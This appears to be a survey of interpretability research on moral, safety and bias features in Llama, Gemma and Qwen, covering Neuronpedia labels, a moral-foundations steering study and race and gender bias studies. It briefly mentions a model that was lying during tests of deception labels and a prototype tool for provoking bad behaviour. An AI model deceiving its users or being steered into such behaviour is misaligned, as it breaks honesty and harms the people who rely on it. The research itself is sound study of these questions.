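In Llama Scope, feature 6675 at layer 24 has the label "concepts and discussions surrounding safety and the responsibilities associated with it". Its top token on Neuronpedia is "safety", with a logit of 1.23, followed by other forms of the word and its Chinese equivalent. None of the top ten tokens relates to responsibility. They also include "unsafe", at 0.71, so the direction seems to represent safety as a topic, whether the text describes something as safe or dangerous. The feature's density is 0.427%, or about 13,400 tokens in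 a sample of 3.1 million. Many of these tokens could concern seat belts or food hygiene, which have little to do with ethics.

The other example is from an early sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled its feature 297 "phrases related to ethical considerations and moral philosophy in economic contexts". On Neuronpedia, the top logits, which show the tokens the feature most directly promotes, include "ones", "it", "done", a Spanish word for "to do it" and a French word for "the one". These words refer back to something already mentioned, and none is about ethics or economics. The label could still correctly describe the passages that activate the feature, since a feature in a middle layer may influence the output only through later layers. But its only support is then GPT-3.5 Turbo's reading of a few passages,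 so a visitor should test it on new text before using it.

### Words, situations and wrong labels

Searches for cruelty, guilt, injustice and similar topics return eleven more feature pages. The table uses each page's label and logits to sort features that respond to a word, such as "cruel" even in a book title, from those that respond to a situation, such as a story about someone tormenting an animal, whatever its wording. Testing contrasting sentences in the site's live test could show that any of these classifications is wrong.

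| Feature | Model and layer | Label, shortened | Tokens among the top ten | Density | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45063 | Gemma 2 9B chat, 9 | Ruthlessness or cruelty | ruthless, cruel, brutal | 0.015% | Words |
| 7379 | Gemma 2 9B, 20 | Fairness and justice | unfair, fairness, injustice | 0.156% | Words |
| 10329 | Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | Safety and secure environments | -guard, harbor, haven | 0.047% | The word "safe" |
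| 4315 | Gemma 2 9B chat, 9 | Guilt and shame | guilt, feel, conscience | 0.026% | An emotion |
| 14286 | Gemma 2 2B, 13 | Regret and remorse | voluntarily, penance, apologized | 0.292% | Situation |
| 12148 | Gemma 2 2B, 14 | Perceived injustice | impunity, unchecked, lenient | 0.341% | Situation |
| 9434 | Gemma 2 2B, 24 | Allegations of misconduct | improper, violations, allegations | 0.542% | Situation |
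| 10961 | Gemma 2 2B, 17 | Cruelty or harshness | Cr, CR, Cri | 0.159% | Letters |
| 29628 | Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | Ethical behaviour, moral judgement | neither, itself | 0.240% | Unclear |
| 6648 | Llama 3.1 8B, 26 | Moral judgement or hypocrisy in politics | border, unless | 0.257% | Unclear |
| 5494 | Llama 3.1 8B, 22 | Morality and ethical reasoning | Kant, 179 | 0.004% | Unclear |

The clearest word feature is 45063, whose second label on Neuronpedia is "cruel, brutal, merciless, savage". It fires on about 470 of 3.1 million tokens, though features in dictionaries as wide as this one (131,072 entries) fire less often on average. For feature 7379, Neuronpedia lists "unfair" with the highest logit, above "fairness" and "fair". Like the safety feature, it covers both a quality and its absence, so steering with it might make a model talk about fairness without making it fairer. Feature 10329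 completes phrases. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "haven", "harbor" and "keeping" and suppresses "safety", as expected if the model has just read "safe" and must predict the rest of "safe haven".

Feature 4315 is harder to classify. "Guilty" is a legal word as well as a moral one, but "feel" and "conscience" suggest the emotion. The top logits on Neuronpedia also include characters from the Chinese words for guilt and shame, so the feature isn't specific to one word or to English, though it may still activate only when the text mentions guilt.

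The best candidate among the situation features is 12148. Its top ten tokens on Neuronpedia include "impunity", "unchecked", "lenient", "lax" and "shrug", but not "injustice". People might use these words when wrongdoers go unpunished and nobody in charge cares. A visitor could test whether the feature responds to that situation with a short story, told in neutral words, in which a guilty official keeps his job. The logits of the remorse feature, 14286, also suggest a sequence of events, in which someone confesses or makes amends, although they include fragments of computer code.

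Feature 9434 has only one layer after it, so its logits are a better guide to its effect on the output. Neuronpedia has three labels for it, each generated by a different language model. GPT-4o mini's label mentions legal issues and allegations of misconduct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's is "allegations of violations". Gemini 2.0 Flash's label is the most specific and describes the feature as following the word "alleged" or signaling potential wrongdoing. If so, the feature largely predicts what comes after "alleged". Accusation is a situation, but text can also describe wrongdoing without accusing anyone.

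The label on feature 10961 is probably wrong. GPT-4o mini described the feature as words associated with cruelty or harshness, but its top logits on Neuronpedia are mostly beginnings of words, such as "Cr", "Cri" and "Cru", which could also begin "crisis" or "cruise". Typing those two words into the live test would show whether the feature has anything to do with cruelty. Without this check, a researcher who found the feature through a label search and steered with it might conclude that cruelty features have no effect on Gemma.

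Three Llama features have labels that sound more philosophical, but their logits on Neuronpedia provide little support for the labels. The highest logit of feature 29628 is 0.20, for "neither", compared with 1.23 for "safety" in the safety feature one layer later. Feature 6648 promotes "border", which would fit both immigration debates and the phrase "borders on dishonesty". For feature 5494, "Kant" has a logit of 0.08, hardly above the meaningless "179" at 0.07. This feature fires on only around 125 tokens in the sample, so its label may come from a handful of passages about one philosopher.

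Samples of this kind are also a poor place to look for situations. Their 128-token prompts are about a paragraph long, which leaves little room for a story whose moral point comes late. Two of the features above are from the Gemma 2 9B chat model, but their pages use passages from the Pile, with no conversations formatted for a chatbot. Newer pages are better in both respects. A Neuronpedia page for the Gemma 3 27B chat model uses 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from chat collections, about 26 times as much text as the sample for feature 3614.

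### How much people have explored

There is little public record of people exploring moral features on Neuronpedia. Language models wrote all 18 labels, and archived copies of the 14 Gemma and Llama pages discussed here show no comments and place none of the features in a list. The copies lack the example passages that the site normally displays, so they may be missing comments and lists too.

Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has little on the subject either. None of its 13 headings from March 2025 to November 2026 mentions ethics, fairness or harm. One refers to 1.3 million "community explanations", but these are for neurons rather than features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents four community projects, none of them about moral features. The closest is a tool for repeating published experiments,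 which its maker had used to draft a replication, in six open models, of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts. Another project, by Melissa Wessel, displays two features side by side, and its example compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B. Anyone could use it to compare moral features in the same way.

Neuronpedia's team and its partners have selected some features themselves. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) links to a demonstration with notable safety-relevant features from Gemma 3. Lin also reported an experiment with "safety dashboards" for particular models. It included a prototype for provoking bad behaviour, which developers could have extended to deception or violence.

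People may have explored much more in private. Neuronpedia hides each person's searches and steering results from others unless that person shares the link.

Researchers have used the site more visibly than casual visitors have. Jørgensen and Hansen took automatic labels from it for their steering comparison, and other researchers tested its labels about deception on a model that was lying, but the labels failed. Researchers in such studies use the site mainly for its labels, so an error like the one on feature 10961 can end up in a published result if nobody checks the passages.

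### Newer tools

In 2026, Neuronpedia added several tools for studying a model without choosing a feature from a dictionary. The Assistant Axis, from January, is a single direction that tracks how far a Llama 70B chat model has drifted from its usual assistant character. Limiting that drift makes its replies less harmful and less sycophantic.

Natural language autoencoders followed in May. One model translates an activation vector into English, and another turns the English back into a vector, so researchers can compare it with the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the method was built because researchers have learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders, but their outputs "don't speak for themselves". Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also fed sparse autoencoder features into the translating model and sometimes got labels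 that matched the top-activating passages. This could label moral features without relying on a language model to guess what some passages have in common. But Lin and Chanin had no explanation for why it works, and they warn that the translations can be made up.

The Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia added in July, lists the concepts that a model is working with at each token. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" tops the list although the question never names the animal. A researcher could test a story about a cruel act in the same way and see whether "cruel" or "wrong" appears in the list before the word occurs in the text. In November the site added *ICA Lens*, which uses independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, to look for meaningful directions without a trained dictionary.

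The blog's focus has shifted away from sparse autoencoders. Three of its first four headings in 2026 mention sparse autoencoders or Gemma Scope 2, and none of the next four does. The site still adds dictionaries, including ones for Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 in May 2026, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* still lists sparse autoencoders first among its tools. It is unknown whether visitors also use sparse autoencoders less, because the site publishes no figures on how many people use each tool.

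## Features for five moral foundations in Llama 3.1

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for moral features without relying on existing labels. They gave models short descriptions of wrongdoing, used the models' activations to compute a direction for each kind of wrong, and looked for the features with the most similar directions. The kinds of wrong came from Moral Foundations Theory, an account of human moral psychology. Yu and colleagues argue that their results support this theory over a rival that reduces morality to harm.

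The paper covers seven model families, each in a base and a chat version. For four of these 14 models, it also uses dictionaries: both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and the base version of Qwen3 30B.

### Five foundations or one

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed Moral Foundations Theory from the work of the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who interviewed people in Chicago and Brahmins in India about right and wrong. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recounts that both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. The Brahmins spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body.

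Haidt and his colleagues concluded that people have several innate moral mechanisms, which different cultures develop to different degrees. They proposed five:

- Care concerns suffering, and condemns cruelty.
- Fairness concerns justice and rights, and condemns cheating and exploitation.
- Loyalty concerns a person's group, and condemns betrayal.
- Authority concerns legitimate leaders and traditions, and condemns defiance.
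- Sanctity, also called purity, concerns the body and the sacred, and condemns contamination and depravity.

The theory proposes a separate evolutionary origin for each mechanism. It traces sanctity, for instance, to an aversion to poisonous food and diseased corpses. It also divides the five foundations into care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities. Later versions add a sixth foundation, liberty.

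The main rival to moral foundations theory is set out in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), which defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. It holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, the worse it makes them feel and the more harm they perceive in it. Because the harm only has to be perceived, the theory can also explain the answers of the Brahmins, who believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from reaching the afterlife, making the father a victim. Gray and his colleagues found about nine meanings of "purity" in psychology papers, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things, and concluded that purity is a loose set of themes with no mechanism of its own.

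### From vignettes to features

Yu and colleagues started with a published set of one-sentence scenes that psychologists wrote to illustrate the foundations. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The set also has a social norms category, which served as the control and contains acts that break a convention without being immoral. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote more scenes in the same style until each category had about 200, and people reviewed them. In a check with 39 participants, the original scenes scored 3.45 out of 5 for moral wrongness and the new ones 3.31, close enough to pass an equivalence test.

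The researchers ran every scene through a model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then took the average vector for a foundation and subtracted the average for social norms:

$$v_k = \frac{m_k - m_{\text{norm}}}{\lVert m_k - m_{\text{norm}} \rVert}$$

Here $m_k$ is the average for foundation $k$, and dividing by the length gives every direction a length of 1. The vector $v_k$ is dense because it mixes all the dimensions of the residual stream without using a dictionary. To relate $v_k$ to dictionary features, Yu and colleagues computed its cosine with each decoder direction and kept the ten features with the highest values at each layer.

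In the earlier three-dimensional example, suppose the care scenes average (3.0, 4.0, 1.0) and the social-norm scenes average (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The difference is (1.8, 2.4, 0), which has length 3, so dividing by 3 gives the care direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine is 1 with the invented cruelty feature, 0.64 with the French text feature, 0.48 with the hospital feature and 0 with the football feature. The French text feature ranks second although it is unrelated to care.

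Unrelated directions overlap much less in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but the ten closest to any given vector among 131,072 random directions would still have cosines of around 0.06 with it. The features that Yu and colleagues found in Llama had cosines well above the random baseline at every layer, so most of them probably have some connection with the scenes, though the cosine doesn't show what that connection is.

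The team ran 50,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, through Llama 3.1. For each feature, they took the 40 documents with the highest activations and extracted the text around the peak. They asked GPT-5.1 to describe the common pattern in neutral terms before assigning a moral foundation, and to answer "none" unless the evidence was strong. GPT-5.1 also rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked every feature that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of these assignments. The team also dropped a few interpretations that referred to things missing from the texts.

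This method is more careful than Neuronpedia's automatic labelling, which doesn't require a person to read the passages. But the human checkers reviewed only the features that GPT-5.1 had labelled as moral, so they could not find moral features that it had missed.

### What the features respond to

The Llama chat model has up to 350 candidate features, ten for each of the five foundations at each of seven layers. The published table lists 26 of them: twelve for authority, ten for care, and two each for fairness and sanctity. The base model's table lists 17: ten for care, four for authority, two for sanctity and one for fairness. Neither table has a feature for loyalty. Each feature in the selection below is labelled with its layer, a point, and its number.

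| Feature | Llama model | Foundation | Label, shortened | Example text | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L23.44965 | Chat | Care | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering | Maggots eat rabbits alive | Suffering, with or without a culprit |
| L15.41465 | Chat | Care | Large-scale suffering and atrocities | Concentration camps | Atrocities |
| L19.90260 | Chat | Authority | Organisational management systems | Maintenance procedures | Topic |
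| L3.96957 | Chat | Authority | Assistants and assistant roles | "assistant professor" | A word |
| L7.35014 | Chat | Authority | Rules limited by higher moral norms | Those in authority should serve others | Moral claim |
| L7.61385 | Chat | Fairness | Strength of evidence in studies | Screening adults for obesity | Topic |
| L15.127154 | Chat | Sanctity | Health, immunity and freedom from disease | How the body breaks down a drug | Topic |
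| L7.114048 | Base | Care | Early childhood development and care | Early language learning | Topic |
| L15.18957 | Base | Sanctity | Christian children's moral education | Teaching children the Bible | Topic |
| L3.3594 | Base | Fairness | Moralised positivity and negativity | Selfish people get what they deserve | Moral claim |

Feature L23.44965 has the highest confidence, 0.93. It is a convincing feature for physical suffering, but the rabbits in its example die from a parasite, so nobody has wronged them. Their deaths would not be immoral under either theory. Under the dyadic theory in particular, harm requires someone who intends it.

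The paper's text contrasts this feature with L19.90260, which it says tracks emotional distress, to show that care divides into finer parts. But the paper's table lists L19.90260 under authority with the label "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes", and the example passage is about maintenance budgets. The number in the text is probably wrong, and the intended feature may be L19.37235, which covers traumatic tragedies and collective suffering. Until someone checks, there is little evidence that Llama has separate features for physical and emotional suffering.

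Judging by their labels, only about four of the 26 chat features involve praise, blame or misconduct. Most of the others concern subjects that often come up alongside a foundation, such as regulation, company hierarchies, health advice and official institutions. The base model's features are similar. For example, L7.114048 responds to texts about young children, which relate to care but don't always involve moral judgement, as with a page on how toddlers learn to talk. Qwen's chat model has a "care" feature for low-calorie food, but it also has a better candidate, L15.130669, which responds to text that condemns bullying and coercion.

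The scenes may explain why so many features are topical. GPT-5 mini wrote new scenes of emotional harm under instructions to use strangers and leave out authority roles and group conflicts. This keeps the categories separate, as psychologists would want, but it also means that the care scenes contain few bosses or officials, while scenes about disobedience almost have to include them. A direction that separates authority from social norms could therefore partly represent the presence of an institution, and the closest features would be about organisation charts.

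Yu and colleagues attribute the missing loyalty features to their sample, since 50,000 web pages may contain few clear examples of loyalty. Features close to the loyalty direction may also have been close to the authority direction, leading GPT-5.1 to assign them to authority. In either case, the gap is weak evidence that Llama does not represent loyalty.

### The shift between base and chat Llama

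The ten features align best with the moral directions at layer 19 in the Llama base model and at layer 15 in the chat model. Alignment is strongest for fairness and loyalty in the base model, and for care and sanctity in the chat model. This could mean that chat training moved Llama's moral concepts to earlier layers and increased its emphasis on suffering and purity.

However, the two sets of results come from dictionaries trained on different text. The chat dictionary's training text included real conversations and a little deliberately harmful material. If it contained more descriptions of suffering than the base dictionary's text, the chat dictionary would have more features near the care direction even if the two models represented care identically. Also, Yu and colleagues looked at every fourth layer, so the difference between layers 15 and 19 is the smallest they could have found.

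The labels don't reflect the shift either. Fairness and loyalty align best in the base model, yet the base model's table has only one feature for fairness and none for loyalty, compared with ten for care. High cosines evidently did not mean that GPT-5.1 could identify features as being about those foundations.

The feature IDs L23.44965 and L27.88535 also appear in both tables with different labels. L23.44965, for example, is labelled as children's vulnerability in the base model's table and as graphic suffering in the other. If both tables held random picks from separately trained dictionaries of this size, the chance of two such matches would be less than one in a million. Either some entries ended up in the wrong table or part of the analysis used the same dictionary for both models. Comparing the two models' dense vectors would avoid this problem, since they don't depend on a dictionary.

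### How far apart the foundations are

Yu and colleagues also tested the dense vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They gave the models only the posts and measured how far each post lay along each vector. This is a demanding test because the vectors came from tidy one-sentence scenes, while the posts are ordinary online writing.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the chat versions of Llama and Qwen2.5, reports that posts about care stood out clearly from non-moral posts in Llama. Posts about fairness hardly did, and at some layers they scored lower on the fairness direction than non-moral posts. If the fairness direction is this unreliable, the features closest to it may have little to do with fairness, which would fit the label about the quality of medical evidence. In Qwen, all five foundations stood out. In both models the separation was greatest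 in the last few layers, but the search for features in Llama stopped at layer 27 (the layers are numbered 0 to 31).

The researchers then compared the foundations, using directions that run from one foundation to another. They measured how far the scores of one group of posts would have to move, on average, to match those of another. In Llama, this distance was 1.18 between care and sanctity and 2.52 between loyalty and sanctity, but only 0.04 between fairness and authority and 0.007 between loyalty and authority.

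Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, so it does not predict this arrangement. Yu and colleagues suggested that chat training had merged fairness, loyalty and authority into a single tendency to comply, because developers reward a model for avoiding bias, being helpful and following instructions all at once. Their later results count against this explanation, at least for loyalty and authority, which nearly merge in all 14 models, including seven base models. These two may nearly merge because they involve similar situations, such as a worker who defies an employer or a soldier who deserts.

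### Steering with ten features at once

Yu and colleagues tested whether the features affect moral judgements by steering the models while they answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. They scored each answer as the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5" gives a score of 4.4.

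The paper compared two kinds of steering. One added the dense vector for a foundation. The other scaled the decoder directions of the ten closest features to the same length, summed them, and scaled the sum to length 1. Both methods steered with strengths of up to 20% of the residual stream's typical length at that layer. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, across four models and five foundations, the features moved the matching score at least as much as the dense vector did.

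The gain was proportionally largest where the dense vector had little effect. In the earlier version's results for Llama chat, one unit of steering along the dense vector raised the authority score by 0.04 points and the loyalty score by 0.08, while the features raised them by 0.23 and 0.30. For care, the dense vector raised the score by 0.24 and the features by 0.52. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that chat training suppresses the signals for authority and loyalty without erasing them, and that features can still reach them.

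In the earlier version, Qwen's chat model showed the opposite pattern, with the dense vector usually stronger than the features. The researchers have since changed how they combine the features and scale the steering, so the features' advantage may depend on such choices.

At the largest push, the features also lowered Llama chat's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by about 3.4 points from 65.2%, while the dense vector lowered it by at most 0.6 points. Steering with features lowered the other three models' accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. Some of the features' advantage over the dense vector in Llama chat could therefore come from disturbing the model more.

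There are other reasons to doubt that these results confirm the labels. The researchers steered with all ten of the closest features, including any that GPT-5.1 had not considered moral, so they never tested whether a particular feature does what its label suggests. The combined direction also resembles the dense vector more than any one of its parts does. If ten perpendicular features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the dense vector, their sum has a cosine of

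$$\frac{10 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

The combination might succeed mostly because of this overlap. The loyalty result illustrates the difficulty, since ten features changed Llama's loyalty score although none had a label about loyalty.

Yu and colleagues scored each intervention only on the matching part of the questionnaire. Steering with care features raised the care score, but it may have raised the authority score just as much. A direction that made the model choose higher numbers could pass this test for every foundation. They report no steering with random directions, which would have shown how often that happens. They also picked the best layer for each foundation by its effect on the same questionnaire, which makes a positive result more likely.

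A separate experiment partly addresses this concern for dense vectors, but it did not test dictionary features. The researchers steered all 14 models along a direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire about general values. According to earlier research on people, concern for others should rise and attachment to tradition and conformity should fall. The scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases, and a preference for higher numbers would not produce this pattern. But answers to a question about political ideology moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

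### Whether separate directions refute the harm theory

Yu and colleagues write that models separate moral content into several dimensions "rather than a single harm-based continuum", and count this as support for Moral Foundations Theory. But the harm theory also allows wrongs to differ. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) accept that murder, theft, incest and disobedience are very different acts. They claim that people recognise all of them as immoral by comparing them with the same template, an agent who intentionally makes someone suffer. A language model needs different directions for theft and incest just to predict what comes next in a story.

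The method of comparison would hide a shared harm component even if there were one. Suppose that a model's average activity on scenes for foundation $k$ is

$$m_k = n + h + u_k$$

where $n$ is what all short scenes have in common, $h$ is perceived harm, and $u_k$ is everything particular to that foundation. The direction from one foundation to another is then proportional to

$$m_j - m_k = u_j - u_k$$

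and $h$ has dropped out. The distances between foundations would be the same whether $h$ was large or zero. In the comparison with social norms $h$ remains, but so does $u_k$, and the five directions would still differ.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for a component shared by the moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model. The study used six foundations, including liberty, and 40 sentence pairs for each, every pair matching a moral sentence with a closely similar neutral one. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones and used its weights as the foundation's direction. The six directions were clearly distinct, with an average cosine of 0.26 between them. But they do have something in common, since the directions for six non-moral concepts,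 such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013 under the same procedure.

What the directions share could be harm, as the dyadic theory predicts, or a more general sense that something is wrong. It could also be emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out. When the study compared non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53. Yu and colleagues subtract the same social-norm average from every foundation, so any similarity among their five directions could come from the subtraction.

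Sanctity's position in the geometry seems to fit the harm theory better than Moral Foundations Theory. Moral Foundations Theory places sanctity with loyalty and authority, but in OLMo it most often grouped with care, at 10 of 16 layers. Sanctity was also closest to care in both chat models in Yu and colleagues' earlier results. This would make sense if people condemn impurity because they see it as harmful, as Gray and colleagues argue. One of the Llama base model's sanctity features, L19.116807, has an example about chemicals in air, water and food poisoning the body, which describes harm as much as impurity. This evidence is only suggestive, because each OLMo direction came from 32 training pairs and the study had too few foundations for a significant test of Moral Foundations Theory's two groups.

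Gray and his co-authors also accept that purity is an important theme in how people talk about morality. Language models learn from what people write, so a purity direction in Llama is compatible with their view. The two theories differ on what happens in people's minds when they condemn something, which psychologists are still debating using experiments on people. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* (2017) reports three studies in which participants judged defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself, which is hard for a theory based on harm to explain. On the other side, Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026) quotes a recent paper by Womick, Kubin and Gray, who changed people's assumptions about who is vulnerable and found that their moral evaluations changed too.

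Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by finding a direction for perceived harm, removing it, and asking the model to judge assaults, betrayals and desecrated graves. If the model condemned all three less strongly, this would suggest that its judgements depend on harm in the way the dyadic theory describes. If it still condemned betrayal and desecration as strongly as before, the case for separate foundations in the model would be much stronger than it is from the present geometry alone.

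## Features for prejudice, group identity and fair treatment

Yu and colleagues' tables for Llama list only three fairness features, one of which concerns the quality of medical evidence. Researchers can study prejudice more concretely than fairness, by changing a patient's race or an applicant's name and checking whether the model's answer changes. Several studies have used public dictionaries, mostly Gemma Scope, for this kind of work.

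### What a label about discrimination can mean

A label such as "gender discrimination" could fit features that respond to quite different things:

- A group feature is active when a text concerns women, Black people or Muslims, whatever it says about them.
- A topic feature is active on talk about discrimination, such as a report on the gender pay gap.
- An anticipation feature is active when prejudiced words are about to follow.

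Anthropic's bias features in Claude, which included features for slurs and for awareness of gender bias in professions, don't all belong to one of these types. A feature could also represent a judgement that someone has treated another person unfairly. The invented texts below show where features of each type should be active.

| Invented text | Group (women) | Topic (discrimination) | Anticipation | Judgement |
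|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse finished her shift | Active | No | No | No |
| The committee published its discrimination policy | No | Active | No | No |
| Asked why he never hired women, the boss said, " | Active | Active | Active at the quotation mark | Possibly |
| Tom got half marks for the same answers as Ben | No | No | No | Active |

Real passages about sexism often resemble the example with the boss, where all four features could be active at once. A language model that labels features from such passages cannot distinguish the four types.

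### Feature F127533 in Llama 3.1

The clearest candidate for an anticipation feature is F127533, in layer 11 of Arditi and Chen's dictionary for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. It fires just before a discriminatory quotation, for example on the opening quotation mark, so it cannot be responding to the prejudiced words.

A feature that activates just before racist remarks could still be responding to the words that precede them. News reports usually make it clear that a racist remark is coming, and a feature for the topic of racism might also be active at that point. Researchers could test this with lead-ins that mention racism but introduce something harmless, such as "Asked how she had fought racism, the mayor said", followed by a quotation mark. A feature that anticipates racist remarks should be much weaker there.

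A quotation in a document also expresses someone else's prejudice. The evidence that F127533 concerns Llama's own replies comes from how Arditi and Chen found it. They compared Llama before and after retraining on bad medical advice, measuring the change at the last token before the model's reply. They think this position probably explains why they found the feature, since features for the content of the upcoming reply should be most prominent there. But the prompts were medical questions, which rarely lead to prejudiced answers, so the feature may cover a wider range of objectionable replies than its name suggests.

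Arditi and Chen published steered replies for several other features from the same layer, but none for F127533. They measured its effect on multiple-choice questions about bad behaviour in general, and removed it only together with nine other features. It is therefore unknown whether turning it up makes Llama more prejudiced or turning it down makes Llama less so.

### Race in clinical notes

The most detailed study of race is Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at layers 12 and 20 respectively, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16K features trained on the base models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model, recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary, and trained a simple classifier on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white.

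The most predictive features were 6364 in the 2B model and 14766 in the 9B model. Given one summary from a Black patient and one from a white patient, using feature 6364 to tell which was which would work 63% of the time and using feature 14766 would work 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

Both features are active on "Black" and "African American". They also respond to medical conditions that are more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Such associations would be easy to miss on Neuronpedia, whose labels come from general text. For example, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fires on heart valve replacements in the hospital notes.

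To test whether the race features affect Gemma's output, the researchers gave it 500 hospital notes and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the feature for Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 points in the 9B model. The researchers also asked for the patient's race and an explanation of each answer. None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason.

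This is strong evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that race alone does. Turning up a feature that also fires on gunshot wounds and incarceration may make a patient seem violent as well as Black. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of notes. The comparison with white patients is imperfect because it used features from later layers. In the middle layers, they found only features that responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell".

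### Removing the race features

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting race features to zero. They began with a simple task, in which Gemma wrote a short case history for an invented patient with a given condition. In the 2B model's case histories, 88% of patients with a history of cocaine abuse were Black. Asking the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and zeroing feature 6364 lowered it to 46%. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, the share fell from 85% to 71% with the request and to 52% with zeroing. For uterine fibroids, the 9B model's share fell from 99% to 84% with the request and to 73% with zeroing.

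Removing the feature worked better than prompting in all three cases. However, the researchers chose conditions on which the feature was strongly active, and the task required Gemma to name a race. Removing a feature for Black identity might make the model write "Black" less often for any condition, without changing how it associates race with cocaine.

The other tasks were closer to clinical work. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into the same real note and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or gave Gemma invented cases of patients in pain and asked whether it would prescribe a painkiller. They measured the racial gap in logits:

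$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{Black}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{white}}$$

A gap of 0.51 means that the odds of "yes" against "no" are about $e^{0.51} \approx 1.67$ times as high for the Black patient.

| Task | Gemma 2 model | Gap before | Odds for Black patients relative to white | After zeroing race features | After a request to ignore race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
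| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 1.16 | No effect | Over-corrected |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.20 | Smaller by 0.03 | Reduced |
| Painkillers | 2B | 0.17 | 1.19 | No effect | Reduced |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 1.67 | Smaller by 0.05 | Reduced |
| Painkillers | 9B | −0.20 | 0.82 | No effect | Reduced |

The researchers zeroed seven race features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model, but this removed only about a tenth to a sixth of the gap in the best cases. Zeroing race features in five layers instead of one did not noticeably help. The 2B model was more likely to give painkillers to Black patients, while the 9B model was less likely to.

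Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes. In that case, removing all racial information could also remove information that doctors need. The dictionaries were trained on base models and never reconstruct activations exactly, so they may also have missed part of how the chat models represent race.

### Race in mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for race features in the chat version of Gemma 3 12B and found none. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Gemma approved the two groups at almost equal rates, 27.1% and 27.3%. The researchers then used 16K dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 at four layers and ranked features by how much their activation varied with race, after accounting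 for income, credit score and other details. The top features had no apparent connection to race.

Yet the model represents something about the names that can affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference in activity between the paired applications and added multiples of this average to the middle layers. Large multiples turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with white names into refusals. Adding differences between names within one racial group had much less effect.

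A study that relied on the dictionaries alone could therefore have wrongly concluded that Gemma had no racial information to misuse. The dictionaries may have failed because the information is spread over many features. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found racial cues similarly spread over many neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The 16K dictionaries may also have been too narrow, and names are a subtler cue than the words "African American", to which the features in Gemma 2 clearly responded.

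### Gender and occupation

Dictionary features have done better at removing gender from a classifier that guesses people's jobs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using Pythia 70M, a very small language model. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by recognising gender alone. They examined the 67 features that most affected its answers and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on a balanced set, which also included female professors and male nurses, rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

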